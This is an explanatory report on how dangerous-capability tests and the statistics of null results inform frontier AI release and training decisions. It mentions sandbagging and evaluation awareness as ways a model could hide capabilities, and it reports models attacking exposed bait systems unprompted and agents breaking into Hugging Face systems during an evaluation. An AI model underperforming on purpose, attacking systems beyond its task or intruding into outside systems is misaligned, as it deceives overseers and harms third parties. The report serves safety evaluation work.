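# Sampled Tests of Dangerous AI Capabilities as Evidence for Release and Training Decisions

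## How dangerous-capability tests inform release and training decisions

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability that any developer has reached. Companies that build these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have to decide whether to release each new one and whether to train a stronger one. They base those decisions partly on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could contribute to catastrophic harm, such as guiding an amateur towards a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for such risks, sets the threshold for the harms it covers at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

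Developers began using dangerous-capability tests to inform release and training decisions only a few years ago. An early paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023), argued that developers should test for dangerous capabilities and use the results to guide training, deployment and security. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) reported an early broad set of such tests on Google's Gemini 1.0 models, which found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on testing for severe risks and guarding against them, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

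### Four forms of test and what each one samples

The cheapest kind of test is a set of questions. A harmless example would be 200 multiple-choice questions on routine laboratory work, such as why a yeast culture has stopped growing. The questions are a sample of those someone could ask on the subject, and each could be worded in many other ways. The answers are samples too, because a language model usually generates text partly at random and may answer the same question differently the next time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry body of AI developers, recommends testing the same knowledge with several phrasings, so that the score reflects the model's knowledge rather than its response to one prompt.

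In an agent task, the model works through many steps on its own, using software tools. The tester might give it a command line and an hour to fix a calendar program that shows the wrong weekday, then check whether the repaired program works. The tester samples both tasks and runs of each task. One early wrong turn can ruin a run that would otherwise have succeeded, so the tester doesn't learn much from a single run per task.

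In a simulated attack, the model tries to break into a stand-in for a real target. The tester builds an isolated network of virtual machines, hides a line of text on the innermost one and lets the model start from the outermost. If the model retrieves the text, it has broken in without harming any real system. The networks, their weaknesses and the model's attempts are all samples, often small ones because each network takes skilled work to build.

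Trials with people measure what a model adds to human ability. Testers randomly split volunteers without laboratory training into two groups, give only one group the model, and have both try a standard classroom exercise, such as making harmless bacteria glow green. The difference between the groups' success rates is called "uplift". The sample now includes both the exercise and the participants, who vary in skill, patience and experience with chatbots. The Frontier Model Forum considers such studies slower than automated tests but closer to the real risk.

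All four are sampled tests, in which the tester runs the model on a finite set of tasks or prompts and infers from the results how it would do elsewhere. That inference is the weak point, because task writers have no list of the things future attackers will try and so cannot draw tasks from it at random. A statistical bound, like a pollster's margin of error, therefore covers the population of tasks and prompts that the test sampled from, but does not automatically apply to what attackers will try.

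### From threat scenario to decision

A company starts by writing a threat scenario, usually with specialists in the field. This is a detailed account of how a model could lead to catastrophe. From the scenario, the company derives a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a capable model, such as refusals, filters, access limits and monitoring. Nobody can ethically test the catastrophe itself, so the company scores the model on proxy tasks that resemble parts of the scenario. People then make the release or training decision.

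OpenAI went through the whole sequence with a model named Astra in the summer of 2026. The scenario was a severe cyberattack, either by a malicious user or by the model acting without authorisation. A model meets OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, "Critical", if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many hardened real-world systems. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

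OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on the first proxy, ExploitBench, a benchmark on building attacks from flaws that are already public. Because Astra might have seen those flaws or their solutions in its training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra gained control of the program far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. Human experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a working attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

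In early August OpenAI had concluded only that it could not rule out Critical capability, a finding it published in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. That conclusion still required human judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and the published account describes success against very few. If OpenAI had wrongly judged that Astra met the threshold, it would have faced some delay and taken some unnecessary precautions.

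Test results can also be used to rule danger out, and errors there do more harm. OpenAI gives its automated tests "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance as signs that a model may be dangerous. When a model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. This is a rule-out argument, the claim that a model is safe enough because tests show it lacks a dangerous capability. The most direct evidence for it is a null result, in which the dangerous behaviour or success never appears during testing. For years this was the main argument for release. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

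The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to build such an argument, and each leans on a different assumption:

- **Relative assessment.** The new model scores lower across the board than an older one that the company already judged safe. This assumes that general benchmarks track the dangerous skill, and a model with a narrow talent for virology could break the pattern.
- **Bottleneck assessment.** The model lacks one skill that experts consider indispensable, such as talking a novice through laboratory work. This assumes that the experts have found a real bottleneck and that attackers have no way round it.
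- **Threat simulation.** People or models attempt a long stretch of the scenario, and the model makes no visible difference. This needs no theory of bottlenecks, but it does need a realistic simulation and enough participants to detect an effect.

In the simplest version, developers go through these in order of cost and move to the next when a model becomes too capable for the current one to clear it.

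### Why a success and a failure carry different weight

If Astra writes a working attack, that shows it can write that attack, unless it had memorised the answer or the grading program was faulty. The tester can check for both problems, as OpenAI did with its newer set of flaws. How much the success matters for the scenario is a separate question.

A zero in the results table of a dangerous-capability test can have several causes. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, run out of time, or needed a tool that the tester had set up wrongly. It may succeed once in a thousand attempts when the tester made only ten. It may have the dangerous skill but fail at an unrelated step that the task also requires. It may also be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, perhaps because it recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

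Much of the difference comes from elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its policy page, in an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. OpenAI's rules, by contrast, treat any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, since users keep finding better methods after release.

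If a score is a lower bound on a model's capability, a score below the threshold does not show that the model's capability is below it. A margin is therefore needed, but nobody knows how wide it should be. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, prescribed a sixfold buffer in scale between the tested model and the danger point. The company dropped the figure a year later because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise one, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

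Null results are still useful evidence, and they are stronger when the failed task is much easier than the dangerous one. If a model cannot repair the calendar program even after skilled people have tried hard to help it, it almost certainly cannot break into a hardened browser, because many unlikely testing mistakes would have to combine to hide that ability. The evidence is much weaker if the model repairs the program, breaks into the practice network and fails only at the hardest exercise, since one better prompt might be enough for it to succeed. Weak models produced many null results on easy prerequisites. Stronger models pass those tasks, so their remaining failures are close to the dangerous threshold and are weaker evidence that they lack the capability.

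When a model fails a dangerous-capability test, testers can partly check whether the test is to blame by giving it to a positive control, a model known to have the capability. If the control also fails, the test is at fault. If the control passes, the test can detect the capability in at least one model, but the new model may still need different prompting or be hiding the capability.

### Can it, how often, and would it

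Test reports often fail to separate whether a model can do something at all from how often it does it under stated conditions. One working browser attack was enough to show that Astra was capable of such an attack. Its refusal rate, by contrast, was measured on OpenAI's collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of those requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

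OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra would attack exposed systems of their own accord. It gave each model extremely hard hacking exercises and left nearby security systems exposed as bait, to see whether the model would attack those instead of doing the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Because the tests measured inclination, Astra's null result is not evidence that it was unable to attack the bait.

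The most common mistake is to treat a refusal as evidence of inability. A model may decline every question about pathogens because it was trained to refuse, and a clever prompt or further training may undo that. OpenAI therefore runs its capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. Readers can also mistake a refusal rate of 91.5% for a measure of safety. An attacker can rephrase a request many times and needs only one answer, so the remaining 8.5% and the prompts missing from OpenAI's collection are what matter to the attacker.

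Even one success at a dangerous task proves that a model can do it, whether testers asked for it or the model did it unprompted. Finding no cases in a sample doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability or that it has good intentions.

### Release, internal use and further training

A public release gives many users access to a model, some of them malicious, so the relevant evidence is what those users could get from it despite its safeguards. A company can restrict or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once people have downloaded them. Attackers could then retrain the model for harmful tasks, so OpenAI suggests in its rules that testers do the same before the weights are released.

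Companies use models internally before release, often with fewer restrictions, and the model may have access to valuable systems. This internal use includes testing, which can itself do damage. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while running a hacking evaluation. When OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical capability in Astra, it paused the internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation.

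Decisions about further training are the hardest to inform with tests, because testers can examine only the current model and must forecast what the next version will be able to do. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, and a halt until the company has specified what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in, not a test score. It held back certain larger runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for longer, and restarted the large frontier run on 28 August, four days before it announced Astra's Critical rating. In the same announcement, it declared the safeguards sufficient for release. The rating settled what Astra could do, so the case for release depended entirely on whether the safeguards would hold. Later in September, OpenAI argued in *Towards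 safety cases for frontier AI training* that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

### What the three frameworks require of test evidence

Of the three companies, OpenAI defines the role of tests most clearly. OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, was still the foundation of its approach. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as models were reaching thresholds the company had mostly written in 2023. Under version 2, every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment. Testers must approximate the most a determined adversary could get out of the model with the strongest settings and the best available supporting software. The Safety Advisory Group can also ask for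 "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by outside experts. The group weighs the results alongside its other information and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests in two steps. Its 2023 policy named evaluations in advance. In October 2024 the company instead required itself to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, arguing that preset tests could miss new risks or set off alarms too early. The second step was version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. For each threshold, the policy recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow, but it leaves open which tests should support the argument. Anthropic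 does not promise to meet all of these recommendations on its own, but it commits to producing a Risk Report every three to six months with its evaluation results, its safeguards and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk is justified.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows why a pass mark would be hard to write. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include such automation. No set of sample tasks measures either condition directly. In February 2026 Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It published a separate report on the risk of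 sabotage by the model to avoid relying on that judgement alone. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists as a limitation that they might be stronger than the company believes.

Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do after a bad result. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic now promises delays only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match a highly capable model of its own, though it may still choose to pause in others.

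Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built around "Critical Capability Levels". According to METR's December 2025 description of version 3.0, the company identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and sets each level at the minimum capability a model would need to follow one. A model reaches the first level for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources in a way that adds to expected harm at a severe scale. The added harm is judged against a world without generative AI, so a model's score on a question set cannot by itself show that the model has reached this level. METR lists Google DeepMind among the seven of twelve companies that intend to elicit a model's full capabilities, and among the eight that have conditions for halting development.

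These voluntary policies have begun to shape law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A single success can show that a model has reached a tier, but a company claiming that its model has not reached one has to argue from the model's failures in testing.

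## What a test with no dangerous results proves

Suppose a tester gives a model 520 prompts and the dangerous behaviour never appears. If the model would show the behaviour on a share p of such prompts, and the prompts are independent, its chance of not showing the behaviour on any of n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that misbehaves on 1 prompt in 100 has about a 0.5% chance of showing it on none of 520 prompts. At 1 in 1,000 the chance is 59%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 95%. These figures assume that the grader recognises the behaviour every time.

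Statisticians work backwards from the formula to get an upper confidence bound, the highest rate still compatible with the test data at a stated level of confidence. For 95% confidence, this is the rate at which a test would produce no dangerous results only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for 520 prompts is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The familiar margin-of-error formula doesn't work here, because with no incidents it gives an estimate of zero, plus or minus zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) reports that Jovanovic and Zalenski pointed out this problem in emergency medicine in 1997 and recommended exact intervals instead.

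For samples above about 30, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (1983). When surgeons were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded them of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above 5%, with 95% confidence.

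Capability tests often have few tasks. If a model tries 20 difficult hacking tasks once each and fails them all, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 14%.

The 95% means that the method gives a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of tests. It doesn't mean that this particular model has a 95% probability of being below 0.57%, or that the test would catch 95% of the models worth worrying about. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts passes a 520-prompt test 59% of the time, and the bound is still correct when it does, since 0.1% is less than 0.57%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls the chance of such a pass the false-certification probability. Keeping that probability below 5% for a model with this rate takes 2,995 prompts.

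### How far a null result should change a decision

The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of how much a test with no dangerous results should change a company's estimate of whether its model is dangerous. It is the chance of that result if the model is dangerous divided by the chance of the same result if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the odds of danger before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth.

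Kaur's July 2026 paper compares a model that misbehaves at a dangerous rate p with one that misbehaves half as often, because halving is the improvement most commonly claimed in safety reports. If a test of n prompts finds no misbehavior, the likelihood ratio of the dangerous rate to the halved rate is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ. With 520 prompts and a dangerous rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the dangerous rate a 44% probability afterwards. With a dangerous rate of 1 in 100, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls to about 7%.

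Comparing a dangerous model with one that is half as dangerous sets a high bar. If the alternative is a model that never misbehaves, the ratio is simply (1 − p)ⁿ, and a tester needs only about half as many prompts to reach the same target. That doesn't change the orders of magnitude, which are what matter in Kaur's sample sizes:

| Clean, independent prompts needed to | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
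|---|---|---|---|---|
| halve the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| cut the odds of danger tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| cut the odds of danger a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

For rare behaviour, the number of prompts needed to bring the likelihood ratio down to a target τ is roughly 2 × ln(1/τ) / p, where p is the dangerous rate. Kaur's two theorems come from applying this formula with a fixed budget of at most N independent prompts. Some benchmark within that budget can reach the target with a null result if the dangerous rate is above about 2 × ln(1/τ) / N, but none can if the rate is below that, however varied the prompts. With a ceiling of 100,000 prompts, a null result can halve the odds of danger only if the dangerous rate is above about 1 in 72,000. To cut the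 odds a hundredfold, the rate has to be above about 1 in 11,000.

The proofs take a few lines of algebra, and Kaur doesn't claim the math is new. They let a tester work out, before running a test, how much evidence a clean result would provide. Kaur doesn't claim that the rate at which models help with biological or chemical weapons falls below the boundary, because hardly anyone has measured it.

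Testers can also move a behaviour across the boundary by changing what they count. If a grader counts partial help as well as complete instructions, the test will flag a dangerous model more often, which raises p. This is the statistical reason why failure at an easy prerequisite is better evidence than failure at the full dangerous task. Skilled attackers who adapt each attempt to the model's last answer can also raise p.

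Kaur's formula also shows that a failure does not always outweigh a clean record. With 520 prompts and a dangerous rate of 1 in 100, a single harmful answer counts in the model's favour, because a model at that rate would give about five on average. At 1 in 1,000, one harmful answer multiplies the odds of danger by 1.54, while a clean record multiplies them by 0.77. One harmful answer and a clean record carry equal weight at a rate of about 1 in 750. These comparisons concern how often a model misbehaves, not whether it can misbehave at all.

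### How the costs of error set the target

Kaur derives the target τ from the harm done by two possible mistakes, releasing a dangerous model and needlessly delaying a safe one. If the first is L times as harmful as the second, release is the better choice only if the odds of danger after the test are at most 1/L. Those odds equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the ratio must be at most 1/(L × odds before the test).

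If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and danger had a 50% chance before the test, the ratio has to fall to 0.01. That takes 915 prompts for a dangerous rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 for a rate of 1 in 10,000 (bottom row of the table). If other evidence had already put the odds of danger at 1 to 10, the ratio would only have to fall to 0.1, which takes about half as many prompts.

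The number of prompts needed grows with the logarithm of L, so raising L from a hundred to a million only triples it, while making the behaviour ten times rarer multiplies it by ten. Rarity is therefore the main reason a test becomes impractical, although L also affects how rare a behaviour the test must be able to detect. If one success could kill thousands of people, even a very low rate is dangerous, and the company has to use columns further to the right in the table.

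The formula can't supply the earlier odds, and people will disagree about them even if they all start from "no opinion". *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that different ways of expressing ignorance can lead to conflicting advice when an event has never occurred, and that using a 95% bound in further calculations to be cautious may backfire. Suppose an old model had no incidents in 2,100 prompts and a new one had none in 520, giving upper bounds of 0.14% and 0.57%. A company that treated these bounds as estimates would conclude that the new model was four times as risky, when the only difference was the size of the tests.

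### Eight test suites against the boundary

Kaur used these formulas to check whether eight widely used test suites were big enough to detect that one model gave half as many harmful answers as another. Four were big enough when the more harmful model gave harmful answers to 8% of prompts, but none was at 1%. At the 1% rate, XSTest, with 250 prompts, has a 14.9% chance of detecting the difference. The chance is 18.7% for HarmBench (400 prompts), 22.6% for AdvBench (520) and 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100). An 80% chance, the usual standard, would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

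Bounding a single model's harm rate is easier. Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5% when the harm rate is 1 in 100. None is large enough for a rate of 1 in 1,000. A model with that rate would pass StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time, and would pass a suite of 2,100 prompts 12% of the time.

The audit concerns harmful answers, not capabilities. AdvBench and HarmBench test whether a model complies with harmful requests, which depends heavily on its training to refuse. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe questions that an overcautious model might wrongly refuse, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur used only the size of each suite and assumed the same harm rates for all eight. Kaur calls putting such different suites on one scale "a deliberate simplification". The audit is therefore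 a guide to what a test of a given size could detect. It doesn't rank the suites or provide evidence about what any model can do.

### When prompts resemble one another

The figures so far assume that prompts are independent, but in real test sets they rarely are. Test designers often write one request and then vary its wording, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group of related prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

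If 520 prompts are written from 20 templates, 26 to a template, with a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 25 × 0.1 = 3.5. The prompts then carry about as much information as 149 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%. This is a rough guide, and Kaur recommends calculating published bounds with a statistical model that represents the groups directly. Few readers could do either calculation, because none of the nine company documents Kaur reviewed reported how strongly its results were correlated.

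The overlap can be large. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) grouped prompts by similarity of meaning in four sets of attacks from Garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The experiment used two small models, and the correction assumes that prompts with similar meanings have the same chance of success. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, is a more extreme case, with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between results on questions from the same rule averaged about 0.9. The benchmark's thousands of questions therefore gave about as much information as 130 independent ones. Accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error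 on a score of 75% from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.

Repeating a prompt can reveal failures that a single answer would miss, but it doesn't replace testing new prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested several models on about 90 safety prompts, first taking three answers to each with randomness set to zero. Models with comparable scores in that first test had substantially different failure rates when the same prompts were sampled more heavily, including at higher randomness. The extra answers don't show how the models would respond to other requests, because they came from the same prompts.

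### Why a clean test may not carry over to real use

NIST's *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. Estimates of the second are more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample. Even these estimates cover only similar questions, and someone planning an attack has no reason to limit themselves to those.

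Kaur uses a simple made-up case to show how bad the mismatch between test and use can be. In it, a model fails on only one kind of request, which makes up 1 in 100,000 of the requests from which the test draws but nearly all of the requests people make in practice. The test will almost certainly find no failures, but the model will fail almost every time in use. Testing more prompts from the same source helps very little. Without some further assumption about how test and use are related, finding no failures in the test puts no upper limit on how often the model fails in use.

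One such assumption is that no kind of request is more than ten times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use could then be at most ten times the rate in the test, so a bound of 0.57% would become 5.7%. A company might defend the figure of ten for ordinary customers with records of what they ask. It would be much harder to defend for attackers, who look for whatever works and then repeat it.

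To see how far existing benchmarks are from ordinary use, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real questions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. A test of harmful requests should differ from everyday chat, so this gap is not a serious criticism of the benchmarks. A comparison with genuine attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

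Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite earlier research in which leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time after minor changes in syntax. The results of capability tests can also depend on the test conditions. A model that fails a hacking task in one hour with a basic command line might succeed in a week with better tools, and no number of one-hour failures can bound its success rate under those conditions.

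### An average rate and a skilled user

Each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour of interest. The rate p is the average of these probabilities over all prompts in the population. A skilled attacker cares about the best prompt they can find, and its elicitation probability can be high even when p is low.

Two models can have the same average rate of 1 in 10,000 in different ways. In the first, every prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working. In the second, one phrasing out of 10,000 works every time and the rest never do. Both would pass a test of 520 randomly chosen prompts about 95% of the time, and both would get the same upper bound. But with the second model, anyone who finds the right phrasing succeeds at every attempt and can post it online for others to use.

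Kaur therefore treats how often a behaviour occurs and whether any method could elicit it as separate questions. A reproduced success is strong evidence that some method can. If the test produces false alarms 5% of the time, one success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 20. In Kaur's analysis, a null result barely changes those odds, however many prompts the tester used.

That conclusion depends on the behaviour being rare even in a capable model. If a capable model would solve half the tasks in a set, and each attempt were independent, its chance of failing ten in a row would be about 1 in 1,000, so ten failures would be strong evidence of inability. The strength of a null result therefore depends on how often a capable model would pass the same test, which testers can estimate only by running the test on a capable model as a positive control.

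### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers who certify aircraft had to account for very rare failures long before AI developers did. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether testing could ever show that software meets this requirement.

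If a program fails at a constant but unknown rate, and the tester starts with no opinion about that rate, then after t hours without a failure the chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000 and only a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. For the median time to failure to reach a billion hours, the program must first run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine. Much the same reasoning applies to prompts, so a tester with no prior opinion who has seen 520 clean answers should expect about an even chance that the next 520 will all be clean.

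Only a strong prior belief can close a gap of that size. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million before starting. Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a belief and found it weak. If a development method has produced a reliable program in eight projects out of eight, a person with no other information should give the ninth a 90% chance of being reliable, far below the confidence required. Combining a good track record with a long clean test helps, but not dramatically. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached a similar conclusion about the amount of testing required in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

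Computers have become much faster since then, so engineers can now simulate far more hours of operation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and wrote that its basic message still held. They argued that once tests are easy to run, the doubt shifts to whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results can be trusted. The same doubt applies to AI tests, where an automated grader often scores the answers. If the grader misses half of the dangerous answers, the true upper bound is twice the calculated one, and running more prompts doesn't correct this. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed limits, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, that other writers had attributed to them. How much testing can establish depends on the system and on what else people know about it.

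The calculation also assumes that the test conditions represent real operation. Engineers testing a flight-control program can study the conditions that aircraft meet, but an AI company has to anticipate people who will change their behaviour in response to whatever the model refuses or fails to do.

### A proposal to certify AI by statistical bounds

Aviation has an agreed failure rate to test against, but Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that AI regulation lacks one. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both call for controlling risk, but neither defines an acceptable failure rate. Levy and Perl propose certification in two stages. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer then has to show by sampling that the system's failure rate over that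 range is below the limit.

Separating the two stages is useful because how much risk the public should bear is a political decision, and a company that has to state the limit in advance can't adjust it after seeing the results. The case for the second stage is much weaker. It uses a method called RoMA, which makes small random changes to an input and records the system's confidence in its most likely wrong answer after each change. RoMA then fits a bell curve to these scores, rescaling them first if necessary, and calculates from the tail how often the system would give a wrong answer. An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

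In one comparison, RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact calculations for small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons. When testers changed single characters in sentences given to language models to imitate typing errors, the scores often failed the check for a normal distribution (a bell curve), even after rescaling, so the formal guarantee no longer held. The estimates were still close, at 94.44% and 93.94% against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. But those results correspond to failure rates of about 6%, and accuracy at that rate is poor evidence of accuracy when failures are as rare as one in a billion.

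Levy and Perl use one in a billion as the limit in their worked example, an automatic emergency braking system. They point out that the developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance with Hoeffding's inequality, the formula behind gRoMA's margin of error. For 99% confidence, this formula requires about 2.3 quintillion independent inputs. The exact bound for a test with no failures would require about 4.6 billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative and might keep sufficiently safe systems from being certified. They present the braking example as a proof of concept, and no real braking system has gone through the procedure.

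They also accept that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, in which case the method would certify an unsafe system. The certificate doesn't cover inputs outside the agreed range or deliberate attacks. A regulator could use it for a braking system that has to work despite glare or a scratched lens. For a model that might help someone build a weapon, the certificate would not cover deliberate attempts to misuse it.

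## From single test attempts to repeated use and later models

Kaur's bounds apply to a single attempt by the model the company tested. Many of the tasks companies worry about take a long series of steps, and a person misusing a model can keep trying after each failure. Within months the company will also have a stronger model. A test with no successes can inform decisions about these cases only if the tester adds assumptions about how steps combine, how fast models improve, and the consequences of a failure.

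### Multiplying the steps of a long task

An agent that completes a task once in 10,000 runs needs about 10,000 runs, on average, to succeed for the first time. When each run takes hours, nobody can afford that. In their tests of Gemini 1.0, Phuong and colleagues got round the problem by dividing long tasks into steps, or milestones. The tester starts the agent at each milestone as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and measures how often it completes the next. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate for the whole task:

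P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step k, given step k − 1)

If an agent completes each of four steps in a tenth of its attempts, the estimate for the whole task is 1 in 10,000. A hundred attempts at each step would produce about ten successes per step, while a hundred runs of the whole task would almost certainly produce none.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, showed mathematically that these estimates vary less than estimates from whole runs. To check whether the estimates were right, they used ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. In these tasks, a model used a command line, ran Python code and solved logic and math questions. GPT-4o attempted most of the tasks, and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo attempted the easier ones. Each model made 100 full runs of a task and 100 runs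 from each milestone.

The method did well when a full run counted as a success only if the model gave every intermediate answer correctly and in order. The true success rate then fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, as it usually would in real life, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks. The method consistently underestimated it because the models reached correct answers by routes that the milestones didn't include. Højmark and colleagues had deliberately picked tasks whose steps depend on one another, which favours the method. They expect a larger error on work such as debugging a big program, where several problems could sensibly be tackled first. In a test of dangerous capabilities, this error is unsafe because it makes the model look less capable than it is.

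Phuong and colleagues used a second method for tasks that a model couldn't complete even when starting from the milestones. The model proposes several next actions, and a human expert checks them from most to least probable and takes the first useful one. Choosing the action in position i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so even choosing the first action halves it. On a ten-step task, a model whose every proposal was useful would get an estimate of at most 1 in 1,024, although it would succeed every time. In Højmark's experiments, these estimates correlated little with the true success rates and were always too low.

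### What a failed attempt erases

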